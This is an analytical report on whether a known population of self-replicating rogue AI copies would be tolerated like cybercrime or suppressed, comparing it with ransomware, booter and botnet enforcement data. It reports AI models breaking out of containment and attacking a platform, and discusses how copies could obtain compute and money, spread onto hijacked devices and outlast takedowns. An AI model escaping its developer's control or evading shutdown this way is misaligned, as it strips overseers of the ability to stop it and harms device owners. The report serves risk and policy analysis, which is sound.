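# Would a visible rogue AI population be tolerated like cybercrime or suppressed?

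## The question and the comparison with cybercrime

An AI model is a file, and anyone who can copy it and find a computer to run it on has another copy of the AI. Researchers have worried for some years that an AI system might copy itself without permission and keep the copies running. One prediction is that the copies, once discovered, would carry on much as ransomware gangs do. These groups lock up victims' files and demand payment, and some of them operate for years although police and security companies know about them. The other prediction is that governments and companies would jointly try to find every copy and shut it down. If discovery leads to shutdown, a rogue AI has to stay hidden to survive. Otherwise, good detection provides much less safety than one might think.

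Both predictions concern a visible population, meaning one that defenders or authorities know exists, even if they have not located every copy. An operation is tolerated if it is known but not stopped, whether because a government chooses to leave it alone, the police have more pressing cases, or an agency wants to act but can't. Concerted suppression is a joint effort by governments and companies to remove every copy, not only the most harmful ones.

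### What a rogue AI population is

A rogue AI population consists of many copies of an AI system that run without anyone's authority and keep themselves supplied with computers and money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer), defines "rogue replication" very similarly. In its definition, the population outlives the task it was deployed for, and no party can shut it down on all the systems it runs on. Both definitions depend on the lack of authority. A million copies of a model run by the company that owns it would not be a rogue population, because somebody is responsible for them and can stop them.

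Such a population needs weights, computers, money and a network connection. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and whoever has the file can run the model. Developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights secret, so copies could run elsewhere only if the file leaked or the AI got it out. Open-weight models don't have this obstacle, because their developers have published the weights and no one can recall them.

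The computers need not be in a data centre. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file) got AI software running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tested. Zhou and Freeman think such a population would grow slowly, taking days to double, but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

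A rogue AI population needs money much more if it rents its computers than if it hijacks them. An AI has no legal identity with which to open a bank account, which is probably why cryptocurrency comes up so often in this literature. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two technologies, uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and that may also have cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. The network connection that lets the copies earn money and spread also gives defenders something to observe.

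Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the ability of an AI to copy itself to new computers, pay for them and adjust to attempts to stop it. Adaptation separates ARA from an ordinary computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human input. A worm with fixed code does the same thing everywhere, so defenders can solve most of the problem by closing the security hole it uses. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator could figure out unfamiliar devices on its own.

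*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) divides this ability further. To sustain itself, an agent must operate without real-time human oversight, acquire and spend its own resources, move or re-create itself on other infrastructure, and change its behaviour as conditions change. An agent could have some of these abilities without the others. One that copies itself well but earns nothing would stop when its prepaid computing ran out, and a single hosting company could shut down an agent that earns well but can't move.

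This leaves open how the population began. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes people who deliberately release self-replicating agents from agents that start to replicate on their own. The difference matters to the police, because a deliberate release gives them a person to look for, but it matters less to whoever has to stop the agents, because an arrest would not shut down the copies.

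The definition doesn't depend on motive either. Some researchers dislike the word "rogue" because it suggests an AI with an agenda. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying that the agents in the incidents of summer 2026 "did exactly what they were trained to do." He blamed lax security. Misra may well be right about those incidents, but copies that nobody controls and that cover their own costs would be just as hard to stop if they were only following a badly worded instruction.

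### Inside and outside the developer's reach

Some of what is called rogue AI runs on the developer's own servers, which is a much easier problem because one organisation can decide to turn it off. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes a pilot assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, of whether agents could run their own deployment inside the company that made them. METR believed that the agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. But METR also warned that the risk could rise quickly, and the models it assessed are now nine or ten months old.

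Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technology risks, described the other situation in the same Associated Press story on ABC News. An agent contacts a cloud computing provider and finds a way to run there. After that "there's no one to turn you off", because either the agent is paying for the service or the people who pay don't know it is there. It could then spread by hacking more hardware or by getting money, such as Bitcoin. Aguirre puts this a bit too strongly, since the provider can still switch off its own machine. But the developer no longer can, and the provider must first find out which customer is the problem. If a thousand copies were running at fifty providers, those providers would have to coordinate to shut them all down, whereas one company could once have made that decision in an afternoon.

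Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types. Breaking in means getting into a computer system without permission, by technical means or by trickery, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means leaving the closed environment in which the developer had placed the AI. Both have happened. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced an autonomous attack on its systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI's own models turned out to be responsible. Sourbut's other two types, full escape and insider infiltration, "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". A rogue AI population requires full escape, in which the AI keeps running somewhere its developer cannot switch it off. An agent that breaks out of a test and into another company has not fully escaped if it still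 depends on its developer's servers to run. Sourbut draws these distinctions because without them people may overreact in some ways and underreact in others.

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining rogue AI population. In October, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had not yet found any self-replicating program completely out of control (*Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停*). No confirmed case has appeared in the news since.

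AI models are close to being able to replicate themselves. According to Zhou and Freeman, models of 30 billion parameters and under can already do many of the separate steps of replication, though they make mistakes when combining them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that these tests left out some security steps, so they are weak evidence about well-defended machines. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet in as little as six to 12 months, which some AI experts find far-fetched, according to the Associated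 Press story on ABC News. Any claim about how governments would treat a rogue AI population is therefore a forecast, and most of the evidence for it comes from other things that governments have tolerated or suppressed.

### Why cybercrime, and where the comparison may fail

Cybercrime is the usual comparison. A rogue AI population that ran on hijacked machines would be committing the same offences as the operator of a botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. (Amodei warned about a botnet of AI agents, which he thought could do billions of dollars of damage.) The copies would be spread over many countries and would get and spend their money online, and no single police force could reach all of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* attributes the difficulty of shutting down such a population to the "absence of convening authority", meaning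 that nobody can bring all the parties together and give orders. Investigators face a similar problem when they pursue a ransomware gang through several countries.

The comparison with cybercrime is weaker for a rogue AI population that supports itself through honest work. A ransomware gang's business is itself criminal, but copies that rented servers and paid for them with legitimate programming work might break few laws beyond giving false details when opening an account. A prosecutor might have trouble naming the offence. It is also unclear whether officials would treat the population as a crime or as a technical fault. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction. A government that sees a malfunction may well contact the developer before the police.

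To end a cybercrime operation, defenders have to detect it, establish who or what is behind it (attribution), give the case priority over others, find the legal authority to act, carry out the action, and prevent the operation from returning. Failure at any step after detection can leave a known operation running. A visible rogue AI population has only been detected, so predicting that it would soon be gone assumes success at all the remaining steps.

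Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from intrusions of this kind at trillions of dollars a year but calls it largely manageable. Much of the defence consists of finding weaknesses at least as early as attackers do and patching them. Societies mostly live with cybercrime and limit the damage. Someone who expects rogue AI to be tolerated can cite this as a precedent. But a rogue AI population would differ from human offenders in at least three ways, each of which may make either tolerance or suppression more likely.

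Police could not arrest rogue AIs as they do cybercriminals, or deter them with the threat of arrest. This seems to favour the AIs' survival, but software has no right to a trial, so authorities could delete copies without one.

No state would naturally protect a rogue AI population. This seems to favour suppression, because many cybercrime gangs depend on a government that tolerates them. But a government might find a rogue AI useful, or be unable to act against one on its own territory.

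Governments might also give a rogue AI population much higher priority than cybercrime. This is the strongest reason to expect suppression, provided that officials recognise the population for what it is and that the copies do enough visible harm to remain a top priority.

### Between tolerance and eradication

The two predictions are the ends of a range, and the middle gets too little attention. At one end is full tolerance, where authorities know about the population and let it grow as far as its money and computers allow. The next step along the range is selective enforcement, where governments and companies go after the copies that do serious damage and leave the rest. Selective enforcement can look vigorous while the total number of copies still rises.

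A rogue AI population might stay contained at a small size only within a narrow range of removal rates. Suppose the copies double every five days, a figure chosen only for illustration but consistent with Zhou and Freeman's "doubling time of days". The population then grows by about 15 percent a day, and defenders have to remove about 13 percent of the copies every day to hold it level. If they remove 10 percent, the population still doubles about every three weeks. If they remove 20 percent, a population of 10,000 falls below a single copy in a little under four months.

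That last figure depends on the final hundred copies being as easy to find as the first thousand, which is unlikely. Defenders will tend to remove the conspicuous copies early, leaving those on neglected devices or with hosting companies that don't respond to complaints. The decline stops as the removal rate falls towards 13 percent, and the population can stay at a few dozen or a few hundred copies for as long as the effort lasts. Whether this counts as suppression or tolerance is partly a matter of definition. The authorities would be working hard and the harm might be slight, but the population would still exist and could grow again if the budget were cut.

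The most extreme outcome is eradication, in which no copy is running and none comes back. Concerted suppression aims at this but need not achieve it, and researchers who write on AI safety forums disagree about whether it could. Even after every running copy was shut down, the weights would still have to be dealt with. If the population ran on a secret model, its developer and the authorities could try to track down the stolen files. If it ran on an open-weight model, the weights would remain on the computers of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, any of whom could start another copy.

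## How known cybercrime operations keep running

Police statistics on cybercrime mostly count incidents, such as one hacked account or one company with its files locked. A single gang can cause thousands of them, so one arrest may end many incidents. Police may also know a gang by name while hearing from only a fraction of its victims. So arrest and charge rates per incident are only a rough guide to how long an operation survives, but they help locate the steps where cases stall.

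### Unreported crimes and unknown offenders

Detection usually begins with a victim's complaint. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Reported losses were $20.877 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024.

Most victims never report the crime to the police. ONS, Britain's statistics office, estimated from a household survey that people in England and Wales experienced about 692,000 incidents of computer misuse (mainly hacking and viruses) in the year to March 2025. Action Fraud, the national reporting service at the time, recorded 55,576, or about one in twelve. In Germany, the industry association Bitkom (2026) found that only a quarter of those affected file a police report. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated Americans' actual losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion,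 over seven times the FBI's figure (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). The estimate is an extrapolation, so the exact number deserves little weight.

If police already know about an operation, unreported crime matters mainly because it makes the operation look less harmful than it is. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with reported losses of just over $32 million. That figure normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and some victims reported no loss. By comparison, *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime 2025*, the annual cybercrime report of Germany's federal criminal police (BKA), includes a figure of more than $800 million in payments to ransomware gangs worldwide, found by analysts who trace cryptocurrency.

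The FBI received only 715 complaints about botnets, with losses of $13.9 million. The owner of a hijacked device often has little reason to complain, or even to notice, as long as the device still works. A rogue AI population running on other people's TV boxes might produce equally few complaints.

Known cybercrime operations can keep running partly because the people behind them are hard to identify. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes offenders who rent servers through several layers of subleases and pass their traffic through other people's home internet connections. Investigators may have to send another country a separate request for each layer, and by the time they ask, the provider has often deleted the data.

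The BKA reports that German police cleared 31.4 percent of the 126,034 cybercrime cases committed from inside Germany in 2025. They cleared 2.0 percent of another 207,888 cases, in which the offenders were abroad or in an unknown place. A case counts as cleared once police know the identity of at least one suspect, even if that suspect is never tried.

Part of the gap between 31.4 and 2.0 percent comes from how the BKA sorts cases rather than from national borders. If police have no idea where the offender is, the BKA counts the case as foreign, so unsolved cases can end up in that group even when a border wasn't the obstacle. Across both groups, police identified a suspect in about 13 percent of cases.

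### Too few investigators and slow legal requests

An older American estimate is much lower. *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 paper by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the think tank Third Way, counted between 871 and 927 arrests for computer crime in the United States in 2016. That was about 0.3 percent of the 298,728 complaints the FBI received that year, a figure the paper calls the enforcement rate. Allowing for unreported crime, the true rate might be closer to 0.05 percent. By comparison, the clearance rate was about 18 percent for property crime and 46 percent for violent crime.

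Their comparison of arrests with complaints isn't quite fair, because the complaints included many ordinary online frauds, while a large part of the arrests were for hacking. Eoyang and colleagues also gave a narrower count of up to 193,700 serious breaches or attempts. With that count, the rate is still just under 0.5 percent.

Newer British figures are no better. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* counts 55,576 computer misuse offences reported by victims. A national bureau screened the reports and referred 2,202 offences, or 4 percent, to police forces for investigation. Police charged or summonsed a suspect for 61 offences that year, roughly one for every 900 recorded. For fraud, there were 1,225,778 recorded offences, 50,715 referrals and 5,530 charges. Among other crimes with a victim, 6.3 percent led to a charge.

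The ratio is approximate because some of the 61 charges are for offences from earlier years and London's police had trouble submitting their data. No newer ratio exists yet because the Home Office left fraud and computer misuse out of its *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) while the police moved to a new reporting system.

The bureau selects cases by whether there is a viable lead, not only by harm. In the year to March 2025, it revised its process to find the reports with the best prospects of enforcement. Referrals of fraud doubled, while referrals of computer misuse fell by 35 percent even though recorded offences rose by 36 percent. A case without a suspect is therefore unlikely to get the investigator needed to find one.

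There are also too few investigators. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026) reports a law firm's analysis of official data for England and Wales, which found that fraud and computer misuse offences rose by 88 percent over five years while staff in cyber and economic crime roles rose by 31 percent. That left about 448 recorded offences per staff member last year, up from about 311 in 2020.

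Investigators who have a suspect and the time to pursue the case still need legal authority, often from a court in another country. Europol describes "bullet-proof" hosting companies that systematically ignore complaints and court orders. When servers are sublet several times, a legal request may reach a middleman who holds none of the evidence. The authorities also depend on slow judicial assistance between countries, so criminals register new web domains and use them before the authorities can get them blocked.

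Foreign governments may not help. The BKA notes that legal hurdles and poor cooperation abroad can make even promising leads fail. Its president, Holger Münch, made a similar point about the 2024 figures, which showed a clearance rate of 2.2 percent for offences from abroad, according to heise online's *Crime statistics*. Some cybercriminals work for a state in exchange for protection from prosecution.

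### Partial action and return

Münch's answer was to focus less on individual cases and more on the structures behind them. This often means a takedown, in which police seize or disable the servers, domains or accounts that offenders depend on. Police can do this without having anyone in custody. The BKA carried out its first takedown in 2021, against the Emotet botnet, and has carried out several a year since 2023, according to heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*.

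Takedowns can be large. In May 2025 police in several countries took down about 300 servers and neutralised 650 domains in one round of Operation Endgame, a Europol-coordinated campaign against suppliers of criminal software. In November they took down or disrupted more than 1,000 servers.

But the operators can rent new servers. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group, floods websites with traffic until they stop responding. In July 2025, 19 countries joined an operation against it, disrupted more than 100 servers and issued nine arrest warrants, of which police could execute two. The group's activity fell at first, but it quickly recovered and resumed its attacks. That month the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, recorded a burst of retaliation against German targets that was larger than any it had seen from the group before, though the attacks did little damage.

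Other police operations have had better results. The ransomware groups Phobos and 8Base declined in 2025 after international police action and the arrest of four Russians. Police action also stopped the group BlackSuit, and another group, BlackBasta, ceased operating after internal quarrels. Yet ransomware attacks on German victims rose by 10 percent that year. According to the BKA, two other groups, Akira and SafePay, mostly took their place.

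It is also hard to tell when an operation has ended. Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, and the FBI identified 63 new ransomware variants. Many of these are run by administrators and affiliates from earlier brands, who sometimes bring their servers and money-laundering channels with them. Counting defunct brands therefore overstates the success of enforcement. Europol expects the people behind BlackBasta to continue under another name.

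After police disrupt a network of hijacked home devices, the security hole that let the criminals in is often still there, and somebody else can use it. Preventing another hijacking then depends on the owners, who may not know anything is wrong.

### Services that ran for years

Archetyp Market sold drugs on the dark web from 2020 until June 2025, when police from five countries closed it in a coordinated operation. Its existence was no secret, because customers had to be able to find it. By the end it had more than 600,000 users, over 17,000 listings and at least €250 million in total sales. Europol doesn't explain why it lasted five years, but state protection can't have been the main reason, because the servers were in the Netherlands and police arrested the administrator, a 30-year-old German, in Barcelona. The most likely obstacle was identifying him and locating the servers, which could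 take years of work on a single case.

Cryptomixer, a service criminals used to hide where their Bitcoin came from, lasted even longer. It opened in 2016, with an address on the ordinary web as well as the dark web, and mixed over €1.3 billion in Bitcoin before Swiss and German police shut it down in November 2025. They seized three servers in Switzerland, one domain and more than €25 million in cryptocurrency. Europol doesn't explain this delay either. The service ran on a handful of servers in a country with a capable police force, so it can't have survived because it was too big to shut down, and whatever caused the delay came before the seizure itself.

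After Archetyp closed, its competitors Abacus and MGM Grand shut down too, possibly because their administrators feared they would be next. This is evidence that enforcement works, and Europol finds that criminal markets now close sooner on average. But a new market, BlackOps, opened in July 2025 with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November. Successors to closed forums appear within weeks, sometimes run by the same people.

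The Akira ransomware group, active since March 2023, was still operating at the end of 2025, even though law enforcement knew about it. It ranked first on both the FBI's and the BKA's lists of the most frequently reported ransomware for 2025. In Germany, it attacked a research institute in January and an insurance company in December of that year.

### A worked example

A simple calculation helps explain how so many known operations survive even when no single step looks hopeless. It starts with 1,000 operations that the authorities already know about, so all of them have passed the detection step. The pass rates in the table are invented. Each cell gives the share of operations that pass the step and the number remaining in the process.

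| Step | Ordinary priority | Priority raised to 100%, nothing else changed | Priority raised to 100%, other steps improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attribution | 50%: 500 | 50%: 500 | 80%: 800 |
| Priority | 20%: 100 | 100%: 500 | 100%: 800 |
| Legal authority | 50%: 50 | 50%: 250 | 70%: 560 |
| Action | 60%: 30 | 60%: 150 | 80%: 448 |
| Prevention of return | 40%: 12 | 40%: 60 | 60%: 269 |

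At ordinary priority, only 12 of the 1,000 operations end for good. If every case gets full priority and nothing else changes, 60 do, which is five times as many but leaves 940 running. Because the pass rates are multiplied together, raising one of them from 20 to 100 percent multiplies the result by at most five.

The middle column may even be too optimistic, because police tend to choose cases they think they can solve. If they took on all 500 attributed operations, the additional ones would be harder on average, and the pass rates at the later steps would fall.

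A government that gives a case high priority will usually do more than assign an officer to it. It can pay for more forensic work, press foreign governments and repeat a takedown when the servers come back. The last column includes the effect of this extra work. In it, 269 operations end for good, far more than anything in the cybercrime record suggests, but the other 731 remain.

Repeated attempts also improve the authorities' chances. If they went through the whole process once a year with the same odds, half of the operations would last more than 57 years at ordinary priority, about 11 years with only the priority step raised, and a little over two years in the last case. Real criminal groups usually break up long before 57 years, because their members quarrel, cheat each other or lose their nerve.

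Ending 269 out of 1,000 gangs would be a major success. Removing the same share of 1,000 copies of a self-replicating AI would achieve much less. If the copies doubled every five days, the remaining 731 would make up the loss in a little over two days.

### Three causes of tolerance

Known cybercrime operations may keep running because defenders judge the harm bearable, lack the resources to act, or have no power where the offender or the evidence is. These reasons are hard to tell apart from outside.

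There is decent evidence that much cybercrime is bearable for the individual victim. Of the frauds in the ONS survey that caused a loss, 70 percent cost the victim less than £250, and in 70 percent of cases the victim got all the money back. Victims said they were not affected at all in 40 percent of all fraud incidents. The Home Office puts the total cost of fraud at £14.4 billion for the year to March 2024, but a large cost that banks and millions of customers share is easier to put up with than the same cost concentrated in one place.

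A government that ranks an operation near the top of its list no longer considers the harm bearable, so higher priority would remove this cause almost by definition.

It would also remove much of the resource problem, though with some delay. Trained investigators are scarce and take time to hire, but a government can move people from other work for a single urgent case. Doing so hurts the victims whose cases those people set aside.

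Limited police reach is the hardest problem to fix. The core of Qilin, one of the dominant ransomware groups of 2025, appears to be in Russia, where German police couldn't reach it even with more detectives. Diplomatic pressure or action against servers in friendlier countries might help. Giving cases higher priority can't recover logs that a provider has already deleted, but it could lead investigators to request them sooner.

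How much each cause contributes is uncertain, and the statistics can't settle it. The BKA's 2.0 percent may reflect a lack of reach, but an offender in an unknown place may also just be someone nobody had time to look for. Archetyp and Cryptomixer suggest that investigators can solve at least some of these cases with enough work.

The word "tolerance" misdescribes how police and the public feel about cybercrime, because it suggests consent. An officer whose unit receives 448 offences per staff member is overloaded, and 91 percent of the people Bitkom surveyed want more police presence online.

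Overload is partly the result of decisions, though, about how many investigators to hire while offences rose by 88 percent and which screening rule to use. The budget made it likely that many gangs would carry on, without any official having to decide that a particular gang could.

The objection does weaken the argument that governments might come to tolerate a rogue AI population because they tolerate ransomware. The precedent is weaker if governments are merely overloaded than if they don't much mind ransomware, because overloaded governments could still find the staff for one alarming case. A single population would not overload the process of prioritizing cases the way a million fraud reports do. It could still overload the later steps if its copies ran at hundreds of hosting companies and each company needed its own legal request.

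## What changes when there is no one to arrest

When police break up a cybercrime operation, they usually try to seize its servers and arrest the people who run it. With a rogue AI population, they could seize the servers but might have nobody to arrest. How much this would weaken enforcement depends on how much arrests contribute in ordinary cases. Some of the best evidence on that comes from a small criminal market that researchers have been measuring since 2014.

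### What an arrest achieves

Denial-of-service attacks flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month. Police believe most customers are minors, some of whom use the attacks to disconnect opponents from online games.

One booter, vDOS, reportedly made more than $600,000 in two years. PayPal then closed accounts linked to booters, and only 11 percent of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Even so, Collier, Thomas and colleagues think in *Booting the Booters* (2019) that vDOS probably stayed profitable until its two operators were arrested in Israel in September 2016. An arrest should also stop an operator from opening a new site the next day.

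Collier and colleagues suggested in a conference talk that police target the people who manage a booter's servers, because the job is tedious and has little status but needs mid-level technical skill. Such people are presumably hard to replace.

Arrests also produce information. Mirai was a botnet behind some of the largest denial-of-service attacks of its time. In 2018 a US court sentenced the three men who created it to probation and community service, which was light by American standards, because they had helped the investigation, identified other suspects and worked with companies to counter attacks. A suspect can also hand over passwords, and police can search his computer.

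Whether arrests frighten other offenders is less clear. Booter operators whom researchers questioned in 2014 weren't worried about the police.

Much of this is lost if the offender is software that can be copied. Deleting one copy of an AI takes no skill away from the rest, because every copy has the same weights. A gang may collapse when its only competent server manager goes to prison, but among 10,000 identical copies, none is the only one with a needed skill. The copies might still control different resources, so deleting one would harm the others if it held the cryptocurrency wallet that paid for fifty of them.

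Prosecutors couldn't offer a copy a shorter sentence in return for its help. But they could search the machine it ran on, which might contain payment records or the addresses of other copies. They could also run its weights repeatedly in a laboratory to study its behavior, which nobody can do with a human suspect. What they learned from one copy would probably apply to most of the others. This could be a decent substitute for an informant, though nobody has had the chance to try it on a real rogue population.

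Deterrence is the hardest effect of arrest to replace. A capable model might take the risk of shutdown into account, but it has no prison term to fear and no ordinary job to go back to. It would be more likely to become cautious than to give up, and only the people around it could still be deterred.

### Measuring arrests, sentences and seizures

Collier and colleagues, then mostly at Cambridge, made the first academic study they knew of that measured how police action affected the booter market. They used two sets of data. One came from decoy computers, which recorded each victim while posing as the badly configured servers that attackers use to amplify their traffic. The other was the running total of attacks that many booters display on their websites, presumably as advertising.

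They then built a statistical model of the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend, the time of year and school holidays. They found five periods in which attacks fell well below the model's prediction, and each matched a known event. This method can give the police too much credit, because the researchers looked for explanations after finding the dips, but the booters' own figures also showed large drops at the same times.

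*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a much larger campaign by the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and the Dutch police. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating, and in May 2023 it seized another 13. The researchers fitted similar models to four sets of attack records covering two years: two from decoy computers, one from a security company and one from the websites of 207 booters. They also logged visits to the seized sites and read the operators' chat channels.

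The table combines the two studies. The figures up to 2018 are from Collier and colleagues and the later ones from Vu and colleagues.

| Event | What happened | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | The HackForums website closed its booter section | 30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017 | A British court sentenced a man in the vDOS case | 24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018 | Police seized Webstresser, a leading booter, and arrested its alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks |
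| October 2018 | A US court sentenced a Mirai author again, amid other disruptions | 40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018 | The FBI seized 15 domains and announced three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | The FBI seized 49 domains; US and British police arrested seven people | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| May 2023 | The FBI seized 13 domains | No clear effect | None |

Collier and colleagues conclude that well-publicised court cases have no consistent effect, despite the 40 percent fall. Other events were disrupting the market at the time, and the effect varied widely between countries. The vDOS sentence had no significant effect on attacks against the United States.

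The longest effect came from the closure of a section of a forum after a phone call between an FBI agent and the forum's owner, though the vDOS arrests seven weeks earlier may have contributed. Neither study can separate the effects of arrests and seizures when police did both at once, and Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to be effective. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found that the December 2018 operation reduced attacks only temporarily.

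Warning potential customers worked better. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency used Google adverts to tell people in Britain who searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets continued to rise. Such a campaign has no obvious use against a rogue AI population unless it depends on human customers.

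Of the 48 booters targeted in the December 2022 seizures, 23 never came back. Two of their operators gave up openly, offering their domains and source code for sale or looking for freelance work, and the rest left quietly. The other 25 booters were back online after a median of 19 hours. In a second round of seizures in May 2023, the FBI targeted 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 returned. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators.

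A rogue AI population would probably react more like the booters of May 2023 than those in the first round. Nearly half of the first-round operators quit, and the AI copies would have no similar reason to.

The comparison isn't perfect, because a booter has to be easy for customers to find. The sites that returned after December 2022 got 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before. The number of attacks recovered anyway, probably because customers found other sellers. A rogue AI that sold services to the public would lose customers in the same way, but one that survived by running on hijacked devices would not. The measured falls in attacks may also overstate what police achieved in December, since attacks often decline around Christmas.

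It would be hard for a single raid to set a self-replicating AI back by even six weeks. If the copies doubled every five days, removing half of them would set the population back by five days. To set it back by six weeks, the raid would have to remove about 99.7 percent of the copies.

### Deleting malware without a defendant

US courts already allow the FBI to delete malicious software from private computers even when it has nobody in custody. The earliest American botnet operation, against Coreflood in 2011, relied on owners to clean their computers voluntarily. According to Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, the FBI told internet providers which machines were infected, and the providers gave their customers tools to clean them. The number of infected machines in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000, but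 the owners of the remaining machines either didn't notice or didn't act.

Since 2016 the FBI has been able to do the cleaning itself under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Before then, judges could normally authorise searches only within their own district, and the Justice Department said that coordinating warrants in all 94 federal districts would be impossible in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that one judge can now authorise remote searches across the country if the FBI is investigating a particular kind of computer damage offence and the damaged computers are in at least five districts. Damage here includes any impairment to a system's integrity, so planting malware on it is enough.

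The FBI used the rule in April 2021. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state had broken into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells, small programs that let them back in. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds remained at the end of March. An FBI agent argued in an affidavit attached to the US Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove the web shells because they couldn't find them or lacked the technical ability.

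The FBI had the web shells' passwords. It asked the court for 14 days to log in to each web shell, save a copy as evidence and send a command that made the server delete the original. Agents first tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert. The warrant listed the web shells by their exact location and did not let agents copy anything else. The FBI could wait up to 30 days before telling the owners. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021), the operation removed hundreds of web shells but didn't fix the security holes or look for other malware.

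A later operation removed PlugX, malware that a hacking group paid by the Chinese government had used to steal information. A French security company, Sekoia, found the server that controlled the infected machines, and French police took it over by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Between August 2024 and January 2025 the FBI obtained nine warrants to send that command and removed the malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The FBI didn't warn the owners, in case the hackers changed the malware first (TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*). Elsewhere, the campaign covered 10 countries and 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese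 PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*.

The method is still in use. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced in November that investigators had removed the malware from more than 100 servers. Gootloader had first appeared about eight years earlier, in 2018, and had infected at least 25,000 computers.

These operations are a useful precedent for a rogue AI population because none of them had to wait for a trial. But they depended on features of the malware itself. The web shells accepted commands from anyone with the password, and PlugX would delete itself when sent the right command. Copies of an AI might not have a feature that lets outsiders remove them this way.

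Law enforcement can sometimes take over a botnet that has no central server. Kelihos, a network of tens of thousands of infected computers, passed instructions from machine to machine. The FBI obtained warrants to feed it false routing information until the infected computers communicated only with an FBI server. That worked because the machines accepted the new routing information and had no way to reconsider it, whereas an AI might notice the change.

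### Rights of the machine's owner

The case for expecting quick suppression is that software has no right to a trial. The authorities could delete 10,000 copies as soon as they had access to them, whereas trying 10,000 human suspects could overwhelm a court system.

The owners of the computers running the copies do have rights, though. Edgar approves of the operations but worries about the legal theory behind them. A single judge hears only the government's side and then lets the FBI change what is on hundreds or thousands of machines whose owners are innocent. If that is lawful for malware, he argues, a government could use the same theory against any code it considered illegal. He wants Congress to write a specific law for such operations, with independent technical advice for the judge and a report afterwards on any mistakes.

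Legal scholars disagree about how much the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, protects owners of infected computers. *Government Hacking*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, argues that hacking by the government is inherently a search. *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment* (Zeitlin, 2015) concludes that the government could do more on infected computers than it had done by then without carrying out a search or seizure. The Justice Department has avoided relying on that theory by getting warrants.

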